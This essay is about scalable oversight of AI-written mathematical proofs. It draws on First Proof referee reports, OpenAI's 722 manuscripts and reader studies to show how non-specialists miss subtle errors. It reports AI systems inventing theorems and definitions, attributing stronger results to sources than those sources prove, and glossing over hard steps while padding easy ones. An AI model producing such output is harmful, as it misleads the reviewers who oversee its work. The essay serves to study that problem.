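# Catching subtle errors in AI-written proofs that only a few specialists can see

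## What does it take to check a proof?

A mathematical proof is an argument that starts from facts its readers already accept and reaches a new statement by steps that each follow from the ones before. Until recently, people wrote nearly all proofs and other people checked them. AI systems now also write proofs of new results, faster than mathematicians can read them. Some of these proofs contain mistakes that only the few people who work on that exact subject can see. Why so few people can see them has a lot to do with how mathematicians build proofs and what readers do when they check one.

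### What a proof rests on

A theorem is a statement that a proof establishes. A lemma is a smaller theorem used to prove a bigger one. Most theorems have hypotheses, which are the conditions under which they hold. The definitions of a theorem's technical terms determine what objects it is about.

A definition can contain an assumption that nobody has noticed. Around 1750 Leonhard Euler argued that in any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame, which also has flat faces, gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic against machine-made proofs, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) conclude that Euler's formula was proved and was still incorrect. That is a little harsh, because the formula holds for the shapes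 Euler had in mind. But his wording also covered some shapes for which it fails, and mathematicians needed another hundred years to write a definition that excluded them.

Research proofs also rest on citations. An author who needs a known result cites the paper that proves it, often without checking the proof. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, know colleagues who re-prove even classical statements before using them, and many others who treat published results as black boxes. They quote the mathematician Thomas Hales on a fundamental theorem of Almgren's whose proof ran to 1,728 pages in preprint. Hales thought he would be very fortunate to work through it in a year, and wondered whether the reputations of the author and editors were enough for him to cite it. So the correctness of a new theorem depends on how well somebody checked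 the papers it cites, the papers those papers cite, and so on.

Many mathematicians won't rely on a result they haven't checked themselves until several experts say they have checked it. According to *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020), this is sensible, because experts with different backgrounds check the same proof in different ways, and each one who finds nothing makes a serious error less likely. Error rates lend this caution some support. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich reports on 656 papers from before August 2026 on the arXiv, where mathematicians post work before peer review. About 6% had an error that required reworking a central claim, and another 30% had one that was simple to fix.

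### The same mistake, in plain sight and in a citation

Take two equal numbers a and b, neither of them zero.

1. a = b
2. a² = ab (multiply both sides by a)
3. a² − b² = ab − b² (subtract b²)
4. (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b) (factorise)
5. a + b = b (divide both sides by a − b)
6. 2b = b (because a = b)
7. 2 = 1 (divide by b)

The mistake is in line 5, which divides by a − b. Since a equals b, this is division by zero, which is not allowed. Line 5 uses the lemma that if xc = yc and c is not zero, then x = y. The lemma is true, but its hypothesis fails here because c is zero. Most people who remember some school algebra can find this mistake, partly because they know the rule and its condition, and partly because the last line is absurd, so they go back and look for an error.

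The same mistake could appear in a research paper, say one about arithmetic on a twelve-hour clock, where the numbers run from 0 to 11 and 12 counts as 0 again. The author has shown that 3x = 3y, and writes "by Lemma 2.3 of Smith, x = y". A careful reader looks up Lemma 2.3 in Smith's (imaginary) paper and finds the statement "If cx = cy and c is not zero, then x = y." Here c is 3, which is not zero, so the step seems fine.

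On a twelve-hour clock, 3x = 3y does not imply x = y. If x is 4 and y is 8, then 3x = 12 and 3y = 24, which are both 0 on the clock. Smith's lemma is still true, because Smith states on the first page of his paper that every clock in it has a prime number of hours. On such a clock, one can divide by anything except 0. Twelve is not prime, and on a twelve-hour clock dividing by 3 is as invalid as dividing by 0.

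Nothing looks suspicious in the sentence that cites Smith, and the conclusion that x = y is not absurd. The reader even checked the lemma's displayed condition. A specialist, someone who works on this narrow subject, would have stopped there, remembering that results of this sort need a prime. A specialist-only error is a mistake like this one, which a competent mathematician from another field would normally read past.

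In a toy case, an outsider could find the missing condition on Smith's first page. In real papers, the condition may be stated in terms that an outsider would need months to learn, and deciding whether the objects at hand satisfy it can itself require research. The outsider may also have to check dozens of citations to find the one that is misapplied. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) had AI systems attack open problems in Banach space theory, a branch of analysis, and then checked the results themselves, which they say included verifying the hypotheses of cited results. They say they chose the field because a checker has to understand the definitions, the cited results and the local literature, and they knew this literature.

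### Errors, gaps and false theorems

Line 5 is an error, meaning a step that is false or does not follow from what precedes it. A gap is a step that the author has not justified, whether or not anybody could repair it. Builders of AI checkers, the programs that read proofs and report problems, make much the same distinction. The checker in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), part of a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad, sorts what it finds into "critical errors" and "justification gaps". A major gap that nobody can repair invalidates the whole proof, while a minor one may just be concise writing. Under the instructions in *QED-Nano* (2026), a checker that finds a gap must assume that the step's conclusion is true and go on to test the rest of the proof. This is a reasonable way to get through a proof, but somebody else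 still has to find out whether the assumption was right.

Gaps are hard to define. If a proof has a gap wherever the author has not spelled out every logical inference, then almost every proof in mathematics is full of gaps, as Hamami points out in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*. If a gap is instead a step for which no complete logical derivation exists, then an author could write down the axioms, write "therefore" and state a famous theorem without leaving a gap, since a derivation exists. A third definition counts a step as sound if someone could routinely fill in the derivation, but filling in derivations is almost never routine.

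In practice, whether something is a gap depends on who is reading. A specialist who reads "it is easy to see that" can fill in the missing step in ten seconds, or notices that it is not easy. An outsider cannot tell which is the case. Geist and his co-authors borrow a distinction from the philosopher Don Fallis between steps that an author checked but left out for brevity and steps that the author never directly checked, which look identical on the page.

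A theorem can be true even if a proof of it is wrong. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he presented in 1993, also had a significant flaw, although the theorem is true. A reviewer found the flaw, as Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts, and Wiles needed another year to fix it.

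If a theorem is false, someone may find a counterexample without reading the proof. If the theorem is true but the proof is wrong, every test of the theorem will succeed, and only reading the argument can reveal the error. That error may not harm people who use only the theorem's statement, but it could harm people who borrow the proof's method. Until someone finds a sound proof, nobody knows for certain whether the theorem is true.

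### Finding and checking

Finding a solution can be much harder than checking it. It takes some hunting to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,633, but only one multiplication to check that 89 × 97 works. P versus NP, a famous unsolved question in computer science, asks roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The question is interesting mostly because so many problems have solutions that seem easy to check but hard to find.

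The clearest recent case in mathematics is the Jacobian conjecture. It concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that take a point in space to another point using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches or squeezes volume near each point. If it is never zero, then no two points that are close enough together land on the same spot. The conjecture was that in this case no two points at all land on the same spot, however far apart they are. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample in what Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes as a very casual social media post. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable. The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

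- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, which is a calculation for a student or a few lines of computer algebra. The rest needs only fractions. Put in (0, 0, −1/4), then (1, −3/2, 13/2), then (−1, 3/2, 13/2), and each time the answer is (−1/4, 0, 0). Three points land on one spot, and so the conjecture is false in three dimensions, and in every higher dimension too. (In two dimensions it remains open.)

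Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog What's new, described the check as an extremely quick verification of something that looks like a massive miracle. By his count, a determinant of this kind could in principle have 1,299 non-constant terms, all of which must vanish, so a brute-force search looks hopeless. That doesn't make the counterexample harder to check, and a reader can check it without trusting Alpöge or Claude or knowing any algebraic geometry. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, had a machine-checked version dated the day of the announcement.

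Five weeks later Alpöge announced another result, a proposed answer to a question Heinz Hopf raised in 1947. He said that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which roughly means that one can label its points with triples of complex numbers, patch by patch, so that the labels fit together smoothly where patches overlap. He attached a paper of about a hundred pages that he had written using Claude. *Transformation*, Kakaes's dispatch on mathematics and AI, quotes the Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid, who found the paper "so poorly written that it will take a while to check." Alpöge agreed. Early signs were good, and one expert, Phillip Engel, did the computations himself and was convinced. But in November *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) still reported only that experts found the construction plausible and that scrutiny was continuing.

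Both results assert that some object exists, but the first object can be checked by arithmetic, whereas showing that the second has the required properties takes a long argument, and somebody has to judge each step. The literature was not a reliable guide either. An influential 1996 paper had concluded that no such structure on the six-sphere could exist, and mathematicians now think that paper is wrong. If they are right, a false theorem stood in print for thirty years.

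Software can do some of this judging. Everything described so far, except for the machine check, is informal proof, written in ordinary mathematical prose for human readers. A formal proof is written in a language more like a programming language, exact enough for software called a proof assistant to check every step. The best-known proof assistant is Lean. The six-sphere result also has a formal proof in Lean. Abouzaid told Kakaes that this gives the community confidence in the statement, but that the work of digesting Alpöge's own proof and connecting it to the formal one had only just begun.

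### The oversight problem

Hundred-page arguments are now easy to produce. Craven (2026), in *Where will all the papers go?*, counts 4,040 new mathematics papers on the arXiv in January 2026 and 6,307 in August, with no matching growth in the number of people qualified to referee them. Craven, a professor at Birmingham, thinks that with AI he could write two papers a day on minor but useful questions in his area, and read them carefully enough that any remaining errors would be quite subtle. He means this to be mildly reassuring, but it is less so for referees, who would be left with the subtle errors to find.

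Very few people may be qualified to check a proof. Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question in optimisation theory, and told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*) that he knew ten people who would very much appreciate a solution. Ryu could check the model's attempts himself, and he rejected many wrong ones. Not everyone who prompts a model can do that. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) reports that websites that collect open problems already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs. For a substantial number of these, no expert has volunteered to vouch for the proof, and in several cases the submitters have said they are not qualified to check it.

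Tao told Live Science that an editor could often spot a bad paper without following the argument, because a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasise the wrong things. This no longer works, because AI can write up a wrong proof well. Bad writing isn't a reliable sign of error either, since the six-sphere paper was badly written and is probably right.

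Oversight is difficult because AI produces proofs quickly, few readers are competent to check them, and the person who must decide whether to rely on a proof is usually not one of those readers. That person might be a journal editor handling a submission from outside their own field. Craven describes such an editor running a quick search for people who have published in the area. If those people's papers were AI-generated and the editor does not realise it, the editor will ask a non-expert to review the submission.

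## What do the subtle errors in AI-written proofs look like?

AI-written proofs that experts have already marked help show what a non-expert would miss. The best public collection comes from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own unpublished research. It began in February 2026, when eleven mathematicians posted ten such problems, gave anyone a week to try solving them with AI, and then released their own solutions. Nobody formally graded the attempts. For a second batch, in June, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited specialists to referee the results.

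### How First Proof graded the proofs

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten problems in fields from computability theory to stochastic equations. Mathematicians contributed problems that they had solved in at most eight pages and had not published. They first tried the problems on several public models, which solved none of them. The four systems then had 24 hours to answer all ten with no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The others were harnesses, programs that call existing models many times to draft and check an answer: ProofCouncil (from a team mostly at ETH Zurich), Moonshot (UCLA) and Momus (Princeton). ProofCouncil and Moonshot ran mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and Momus on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Server errors at OpenAI stopped ProofCouncil from answering one problem, which left 39 solutions.

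Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met at Harvard to read them. It had taken several rounds of invitations to find that many. Two or three of them read each solution without knowing which system had written it, and chose one of four grades:

- **Essentially flawless:** any disagreements are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** there are a few errors, which are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but a flaw in carrying it out would take significant work to fix.
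- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to imagine a mathematician with the relevant knowledge fixing the error. The revision was minor if the referee was confident enough in that fix that nobody would need to review it, and major otherwise. This test gives the vague notion of a gap a practical meaning, but only a specialist can apply it, because only a specialist knows what another specialist could fix. A solution could therefore pass with a mathematical error in it. Bad writing and bad citations alone could not push a correct and comprehensible solution below minor revisions.

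The editors turned the referees' recommendations into one decision per solution.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All four | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 received one of the top two grades, which counted as a pass, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil had passing solutions to one more problem than ChatGPT and cost about 27 times as much to run. The team behind Momus found signs that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted at least four of its calls, which probably worsened its results.

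These referees worked under much better conditions than most people who judge AI-written proofs. The solutions were at most twelve pages long, and every problem had a known answer. In several reports, the referees compare the AI's argument with the contributor's own, which nobody can do for a new theorem.

Many of the 22 failures were not subtle. In at least five, the system reported that its solution was incomplete, and Momus twice tried to prove a false statement. In Problem 4, which is about four-dimensional boxes, a patient outsider could have found the error in two inequalities on Momus's first page. A referee refuted them by changing the scale. If every length doubles, the left side grows by a factor of 16 and the right side by a factor of 32, so neither inequality can hold at every size.

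### Citations that prove slightly less than the proof needs

Problem 5 was about an equation for something like a string that is pinned at both ends and shaken forever by random noise. Over time the string's shapes can settle into a stable statistical pattern, called an invariant measure. The contributors asked whether more than one such pattern can exist. ProofCouncil proved that more than one cannot, and all three referees rated its solution essentially flawless.

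ChatGPT also claimed a complete proof, and all three referees rejected it. Its argument that a pattern exists was fine. To show that there is only one, it cited a known result and said that a certain property holds from every starting shape, but the result establishes this only for *almost* every starting shape.

We can see the difference with a fly in a house that has two rooms and a locked door between them. If the fly starts in the left room, it wanders all over that room forever, and its positions settle into a pattern that gives weight to every part of the left room and none to the right room. The claim "the fly only ever visits places to which this pattern gives weight" is true if the fly starts anywhere in the left room and false if it starts anywhere in the right room. Mathematicians say that a claim holds almost everywhere if the exceptions have a total weight of zero. The pattern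 gives the whole right room a weight of zero, so by that measure the claim holds almost everywhere.

No fly could live in the right room if the claim held everywhere, but it holds only almost everywhere, so a second fly can live there with its own pattern. ChatGPT's property also held only almost everywhere, so it did not rule out a second pattern among the exceptions, and the contributors had asked whether there was one.

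Abouzaid and colleagues write that this error would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate. ChatGPT called the property the "key point" of its argument, but a reader who went straight there would have found a real result from the right part of the subject, with one word missing from its statement. Testing the theorem would not have revealed the error, because the theorem is true. The contributors say that their own proof took four or five weeks and needed the right mix of people, since some had the idea for uniqueness and others knew how to prove the estimates behind it. Checking a proof like this may well take more than one kind of specialist too.

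ChatGPT made a similar error in Problem 2, but it did little harm. The proof required a smooth way of placing a Möbius band, a strip with a half-twist, in space without stretching it, and ChatGPT credited one to Michael Sadowsky. Sadowsky's construction is only C¹, so the surface has no creases but its curvature can jump. Halpern and Weaver had published a smooth construction in 1977, so changing the reference fixed the error, and the solution passed with minor revisions. In both problems, ChatGPT cited a source for a slightly stronger result than the source proves. An outsider who looked up both sources might notice the discrepancies, but would also have to know whether another paper proves the missing part.

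Sometimes no paper proves the missing fact, even though it is probably true. Problem 8 is about matroids, which are an abstract version of linear independence. The task is to determine whether a certain symmetry of one collection of objects extends to a larger collection. ProofCouncil's proof states that a certain equation describes a "flag of valuated matroids", which is roughly a nested sequence of the right sort of objects. The proof presents this as a known fact and cites two papers, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant.

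The referees concluded that the general fact is not in the literature. They thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time on ideas for proving it, but agreed that a proof would take substantial work. They debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the paper, and the editors rejected it. ProofCouncil left a gap in the proof, but nobody has shown that the step is false. An outsider who opened the first paper would have found the same fact with a narrower hypothesis, much as Smith's lemma held only for clocks with a prime number of hours.

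Before the test, the contributors gave an advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of guessing the right answer and constructing the symmetry, and a 40–50% chance of verifying clearly and correctly that the construction works.

### Theorems and definitions that do not exist

In Problem 4, Larry Guth of MIT asked for a proof about maps that never enlarge areas and that take one four-dimensional box onto another. ChatGPT quoted a theorem that is essentially the one Guth wanted and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. The paper contains no such statement. One referee said that ChatGPT "trivially deduces the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated." All three referees spotted the error.

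This error probably takes the least expertise to find of those described here. Anyone can open Guth's paper to Proposition 9.1 and compare the two statements. But a reader may not think to check, because Guth is a person one would expect to have proved such a result.

The same mistake was harder to catch in Problem 3, which is about adding up weighted coin tosses. Moonshot and ChatGPT each based their proofs on two lemmas that the referees could not find in the published papers cited for them. The referees constructed an explicit counterexample to one of Moonshot's lemmas. One of ChatGPT's lemmas was slightly stronger than a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is an open problem, so ChatGPT had cited as known a result that nobody has proved. To someone who has never heard of the conjecture, the lemma looks like an ordinary textbook inequality about averages. Even if they fail to find it in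 the cited paper, they may reasonably assume that it is in another one.

Momus's solution to Problem 10 rests on an invented definition. The task was to show that certain von Neumann algebras, which generalize algebras of matrices to infinite dimensions, have a property called proper proximality. One referee called Momus's definition of this property "plainly wrong". Momus cited a paper to support it, but that paper appeared before anyone had defined the property for algebras this general. The referee concluded that Momus's strategy had nothing to do with the problem.

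A wrong definition is hard for an outsider to catch, because people usually check a proof by asking whether each step follows from the ones before. Every step after a wrong definition could pass that test, and the proof would still be about something else. To catch the error, the outsider would have to know what proper proximality is, or find a reliable source and check that Momus's wording means the same thing. Software faults damaged Momus's run, so this case is poor evidence of how often a better system would invent a definition.

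### Care in the easy steps

The referees repeatedly noticed that AI systems worked through the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps. Moonshot's solution to Problem 9, for example, explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 8 was generally lucid, but it spent a long time on easy material and covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph, which said that "standard arguments" were enough and cited several important works that do not bear on the claim. In Problem 10, ChatGPT did not prove the main technical result. It cited a paper without explaining how to apply it, and a referee judged that the approach works but requires a significant amount of additional argument. Momus's solution to Problem 6 had no mathematical errors that the referees could find until the end, where it used an unjustified claim to finish the proof.

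I think this pattern is worse for outsiders than randomly scattered errors would be. An outsider can check the routine steps, and would naturally trust the author more after finding page after page of them correct, even though the author was never likely to get those steps wrong. So someone who has checked 95% of such a proof may have learned very little about whether it is right.

An outsider could sensibly start with the places where a proof gives a citation or the word "standard" instead of details, but many correct proofs have such places too. In Problem 9, ProofCouncil called some results standard that come from recent papers and did not cite those papers in the text, yet its proof passed. Moonshot's solution to Problem 7 uses the word "admissible" throughout without defining it, but the referees guessed the meaning and found the mathematics correct. Moonshot's solution to Problem 6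 was also correct, although one referee found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line."

Bad citations are not a reliable sign either. Seven of ChatGPT's ten solutions contained at least one citation that was wrong or did not support the claim, and two of those seven passed. Other solutions left out important citations. In Problem 2, ProofCouncil and Moonshot both followed a paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem, without citing it. They even used the same labels as his diagrams. Such an omission is bad manners, and it also keeps readers from learning that they could compare the new argument with a refereed version.

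### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Most AI-written mathematics gets far less refereeing than this. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It had given an internal model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that each result took, on average, the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

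Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the figures four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which are sometimes quick to check. Nearly all the others are general arguments, which somebody has to follow unless they came with a formal proof. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for just ten results, so readers have only the finished text for the rest.

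The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. One had a sign error, with +1 where it should have had −1. With the correct sign, a hypothesis of a theorem that the manuscript cited failed, so the theorem no longer applied. The other two manuscripts were withdrawn because they depended on the faulty construction.

School algebra has a simple version of this. Every positive number has a real square root. Suppose a paper calculates some quantity as +1, cites this theorem, and takes the square root. If the quantity is really −1, it has no real square root, and the constructions that use that root in two later papers fail. The later papers may contain no mistake apart from relying on the first one.

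An outsider could find a wrong sign by redoing the calculation, but a long paper has many signs, and an outsider has no particular reason to suspect any one of them. A specialist who already knew what sign to expect might find the error faster.

By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs, which Leech and colleagues call normal in frontier mathematics. Together with the withdrawals, this makes 17, or about 2% of the manuscripts. Gehrunger reports an error that required reworking a central claim in 6% of arXiv papers. I would not read much into the difference, because the 2% counts only errors found in four days, and few of the manuscripts can have had a careful specialist reader by then.

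Liu reports that an AI checker has since found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints and that experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) looks for new mathematical methods in 38 of the 372 groups of results. It also finds adaptations of older work whose sources need closer acknowledgment, and adds that its own assessments would be stronger if experts refereed them.

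### The third batch and the systems that followed

First Proof ran a third batch in October, with ten new problems, five systems and again about thirty referees. This time the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). Wrong answers could now score below zero, to encourage systems to give no answer when they could not solve a problem. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that scores ran from −1 to 1 and that a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or higher.

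| System | Main model | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil had received passing grades on six problems in June. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives the best June score as "six or seven", presumably because of the problem that ProofCouncil lost to server errors. OpenAI's own model went from five to seven. First Proof (2026) notes that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, and that every solution from Humanize, the only entrant built on a model that anyone can download, contained major errors.

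Siege, which Anthropic built, declined to answer five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. An outsider therefore could not have assumed that a solution was correct just because Siege submitted one. One run on ten problems is too small a sample to show how reliably such a system declines the problems it can't solve.

First Proof reports that the leading models also cited the literature substantially better than in June, but gaps remained. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. An inadequate citation may only fail to give someone credit, and doesn't necessarily mean that a step is unsupported. Still, citations concealed several of the worst errors in June, so this weakness is concerning. The writing was also generally poor, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers had a negative average score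 for exposition.

Systems stronger than the ones First Proof tested have already appeared. In November Alpöge announced that he had worked with Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. According to Liu, Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note, with no conventional paper for a referee to read.

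The pass rates from June are therefore out of date. Crude errors like Momus's inequalities should become rarer, but I am less sure that subtler ones will. The model behind OpenAI's October release was solving problems that had been open for years, but one of its manuscripts failed because it cited a theorem whose hypothesis did not hold.

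## How often do reviewers outside the speciality miss errors?

An outsider can miss an error in a proof for at least three reasons. They may not know the result a step relies on, they may trust fluent text too much, or they may run out of time. More time helps a hurried reader but may do little for someone who doesn't know the field.

There is no reliable figure for how often reviewers outside the speciality miss the errors that specialists catch in AI-written research proofs. To measure this, one could give proofs that specialists have already marked to competent mathematicians from other fields and count the errors they miss. If anyone has published such an experiment, it is not well known. But researchers have run many experiments on easier material, including short student proofs, medical papers with planted errors, and answers from older AI models.

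### Students and mathematicians reading short proofs

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, asked eight American undergraduates to judge four short arguments for the same theorem: if n² is divisible by 3, then n is divisible by 3. Other students had written the arguments, and only one is a valid proof. The most deceptive of the others begins like this:

1. Let n be a positive integer such that n² is a multiple of 3.
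2. Then n = 3m, where m is a positive integer.
3. So n² = (3m)² = 9m² = 3(3m²).

Line 2 assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. The rest proves only the converse of the theorem, that if n is divisible by 3, then so is n². At first only two of the eight students saw that this was not a proof, and four said that it was. One student liked it and said she could "see it better than the rest." The students mostly checked details such as notation, and rarely asked whether the whole argument ran in the right direction.

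At first 46% of the students' 32 verdicts were correct, and by the end of the interviews, which lasted about an hour, 81% were. The interviewer, who was also their teacher, asked questions but never told them whether an argument was valid. The students could answer "unsure" at the start but had to choose at the end, and the number of wrong verdicts fell only from eight to six. The results are therefore weaker evidence than the percentages suggest that time and a second look help readers judge proofs correctly.

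Nine years later, Inglis and Alcock gave these four arguments and two more to 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University (*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*).

| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confused argument by odd and even cases | 0 | 9 |
| 2. The one that Selden and Selden call valid | 7 | 11 |
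| 3. Leaves out the crucial step | 5 | 4 |
| 4. Proves the converse | 0 | 11 |
| 5. Calculus argument with an unjustified step | 6 | 11 |
| 6. Relies on a false statement about primes | 0 | 8 |

Arguments 1, 4 and 6 contain clear mistakes. The mathematicians always rejected them, while the students accepted them about half the time. Argument 6 includes the claim that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. This is false for 9, whose only prime factor is 3.

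The AI systems in First Proof made the same sort of mistake when they stated false lemmas as if they were well known. But a mathematician can refute the claim about primes with a one-digit number, and false research lemmas are rarely that easy to refute. The mathematicians' perfect score on these three arguments is therefore weak evidence of how they would do on a research proof in somebody else's field.

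Inglis and Alcock also tracked where people looked. The two groups took about the same time, but the students spent 55% of it on formulae and the mathematicians 45%. The mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. In argument 6, they did this especially where a line needed a reason that the author had not given, and Inglis and Alcock suggest that they were trying to work it out. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, a later eye-tracking study that used entire research papers, found no evidence that mathematicians skim a proof before reading it in detail.

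Looking for the missing reason is a good habit if the reader can supply it, but rereading the previous line does not help when the reason is a theorem in another paper.

Even when mathematicians notice a doubtful step, they often settle for less than a proof of it. *How mathematicians obtain conviction* (Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos) describes an earlier study in which eight mathematicians read several short arguments and were unsure about a step 77 times. They proved the step in 15 of these cases, used an informal argument in 33, and tried examples, sometimes only one, in 19.

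Trying examples can expose a false step, but a reader who picks the wrong ones may conclude that the step is sound. The earlier claim about a twelve-hour clock was that if 3x = 3y, then x = y. Someone who tries x = 1 and y = 2 gets 3 and 6, which are different, and finds no problem. The claim fails only when x and y differ by a multiple of 4, as 4 and 8 do, and a reader who doesn't know why the clock needs a prime number of hours has no reason to try such pairs.

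### When a reader sees the gap and accepts it

Argument 5 split the mathematicians six to six, so Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, gave 109 mathematicians a calculus argument for the same theorem, that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant. For any power k except −1, the integral of xᵏ is (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) plus a constant. As k approaches −1, this expression approaches ln x, and xᵏ approaches 1/x. The theorem is supposed to follow from these two limits.

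The argument relies on the limit of the integrals being equal to the integral of the limit, which isn't always true. For example, a spike that starts at 0 and has width 1/n and height n has area 1 for every n, but at any fixed point to the right of 0 the curve eventually drops to zero as the spike narrows. The limit of the areas is therefore 1, while the area under the limiting curve is 0. Swapping the limit and the integral is valid for powers of x, but the argument doesn't include the justification.

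Of the 109 mathematicians, 29 judged the argument valid and 80 judged it invalid. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, compared with 17% of the pure mathematicians. To find out whether those who accepted it had failed to notice the swap, Inglis and colleagues told everyone that a mathematician had objected to the swap. Most called the objection reasonable, but 24 of the 29 who had accepted the argument said the objection was not enough to make it invalid.

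So most of these people had accepted a gap that others would not, rather than missed an error in the usual sense. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity. The philosopher Giaquinto argues in *Mathematical proof* (2016) that the data do not support the stronger conclusion that there is no objective standard of proof. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (2019), Weber and Czocher had 94 mathematicians judge five arguments. The mathematicians largely agreed about ordinary proofs but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, which they considered atypical.

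The swap of limit and integral did no harm here, because anyone trained in analysis could justify it, but ProofCouncil's gap in First Proof's matroid problem would have taken substantial work to fill. A reader who is relaxed about omitted details may treat the two gaps alike, so it may not be enough to tell them that a gap exists without also telling them how hard it is to fill.

### Errors planted in medical papers

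Medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in papers. Schroter and colleagues (2008) put nine major and five minor errors into each of three reports of clinical trials and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that they found an average of between 2.58 and 3 of the nine major errors. The researchers had removed the authors' names, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, so a famous name could not have reassured the reviewers.

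In two studies from 1998, reviewers missed errors that had been planted in papers. Godlee and colleagues planted eight errors in a paper, and no reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers a made-up paper with deliberate errors. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* reports that 68% of the reviewers did not realise that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions.

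Reviewers also do badly with natural errors, though planted ones might be harder to spot. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* reports that reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of real trials.

The medical studies don't show that a mathematician misses two thirds of the errors in a proof. A medical reviewer who has found two serious faults can recommend rejection and stop looking, so the averages may understate what reviewers can find. Mathematics referees also read differently and often take much longer. A medical reviewer often has to judge what happened in a hospital from a short description, while most of a mathematical argument is on the page.

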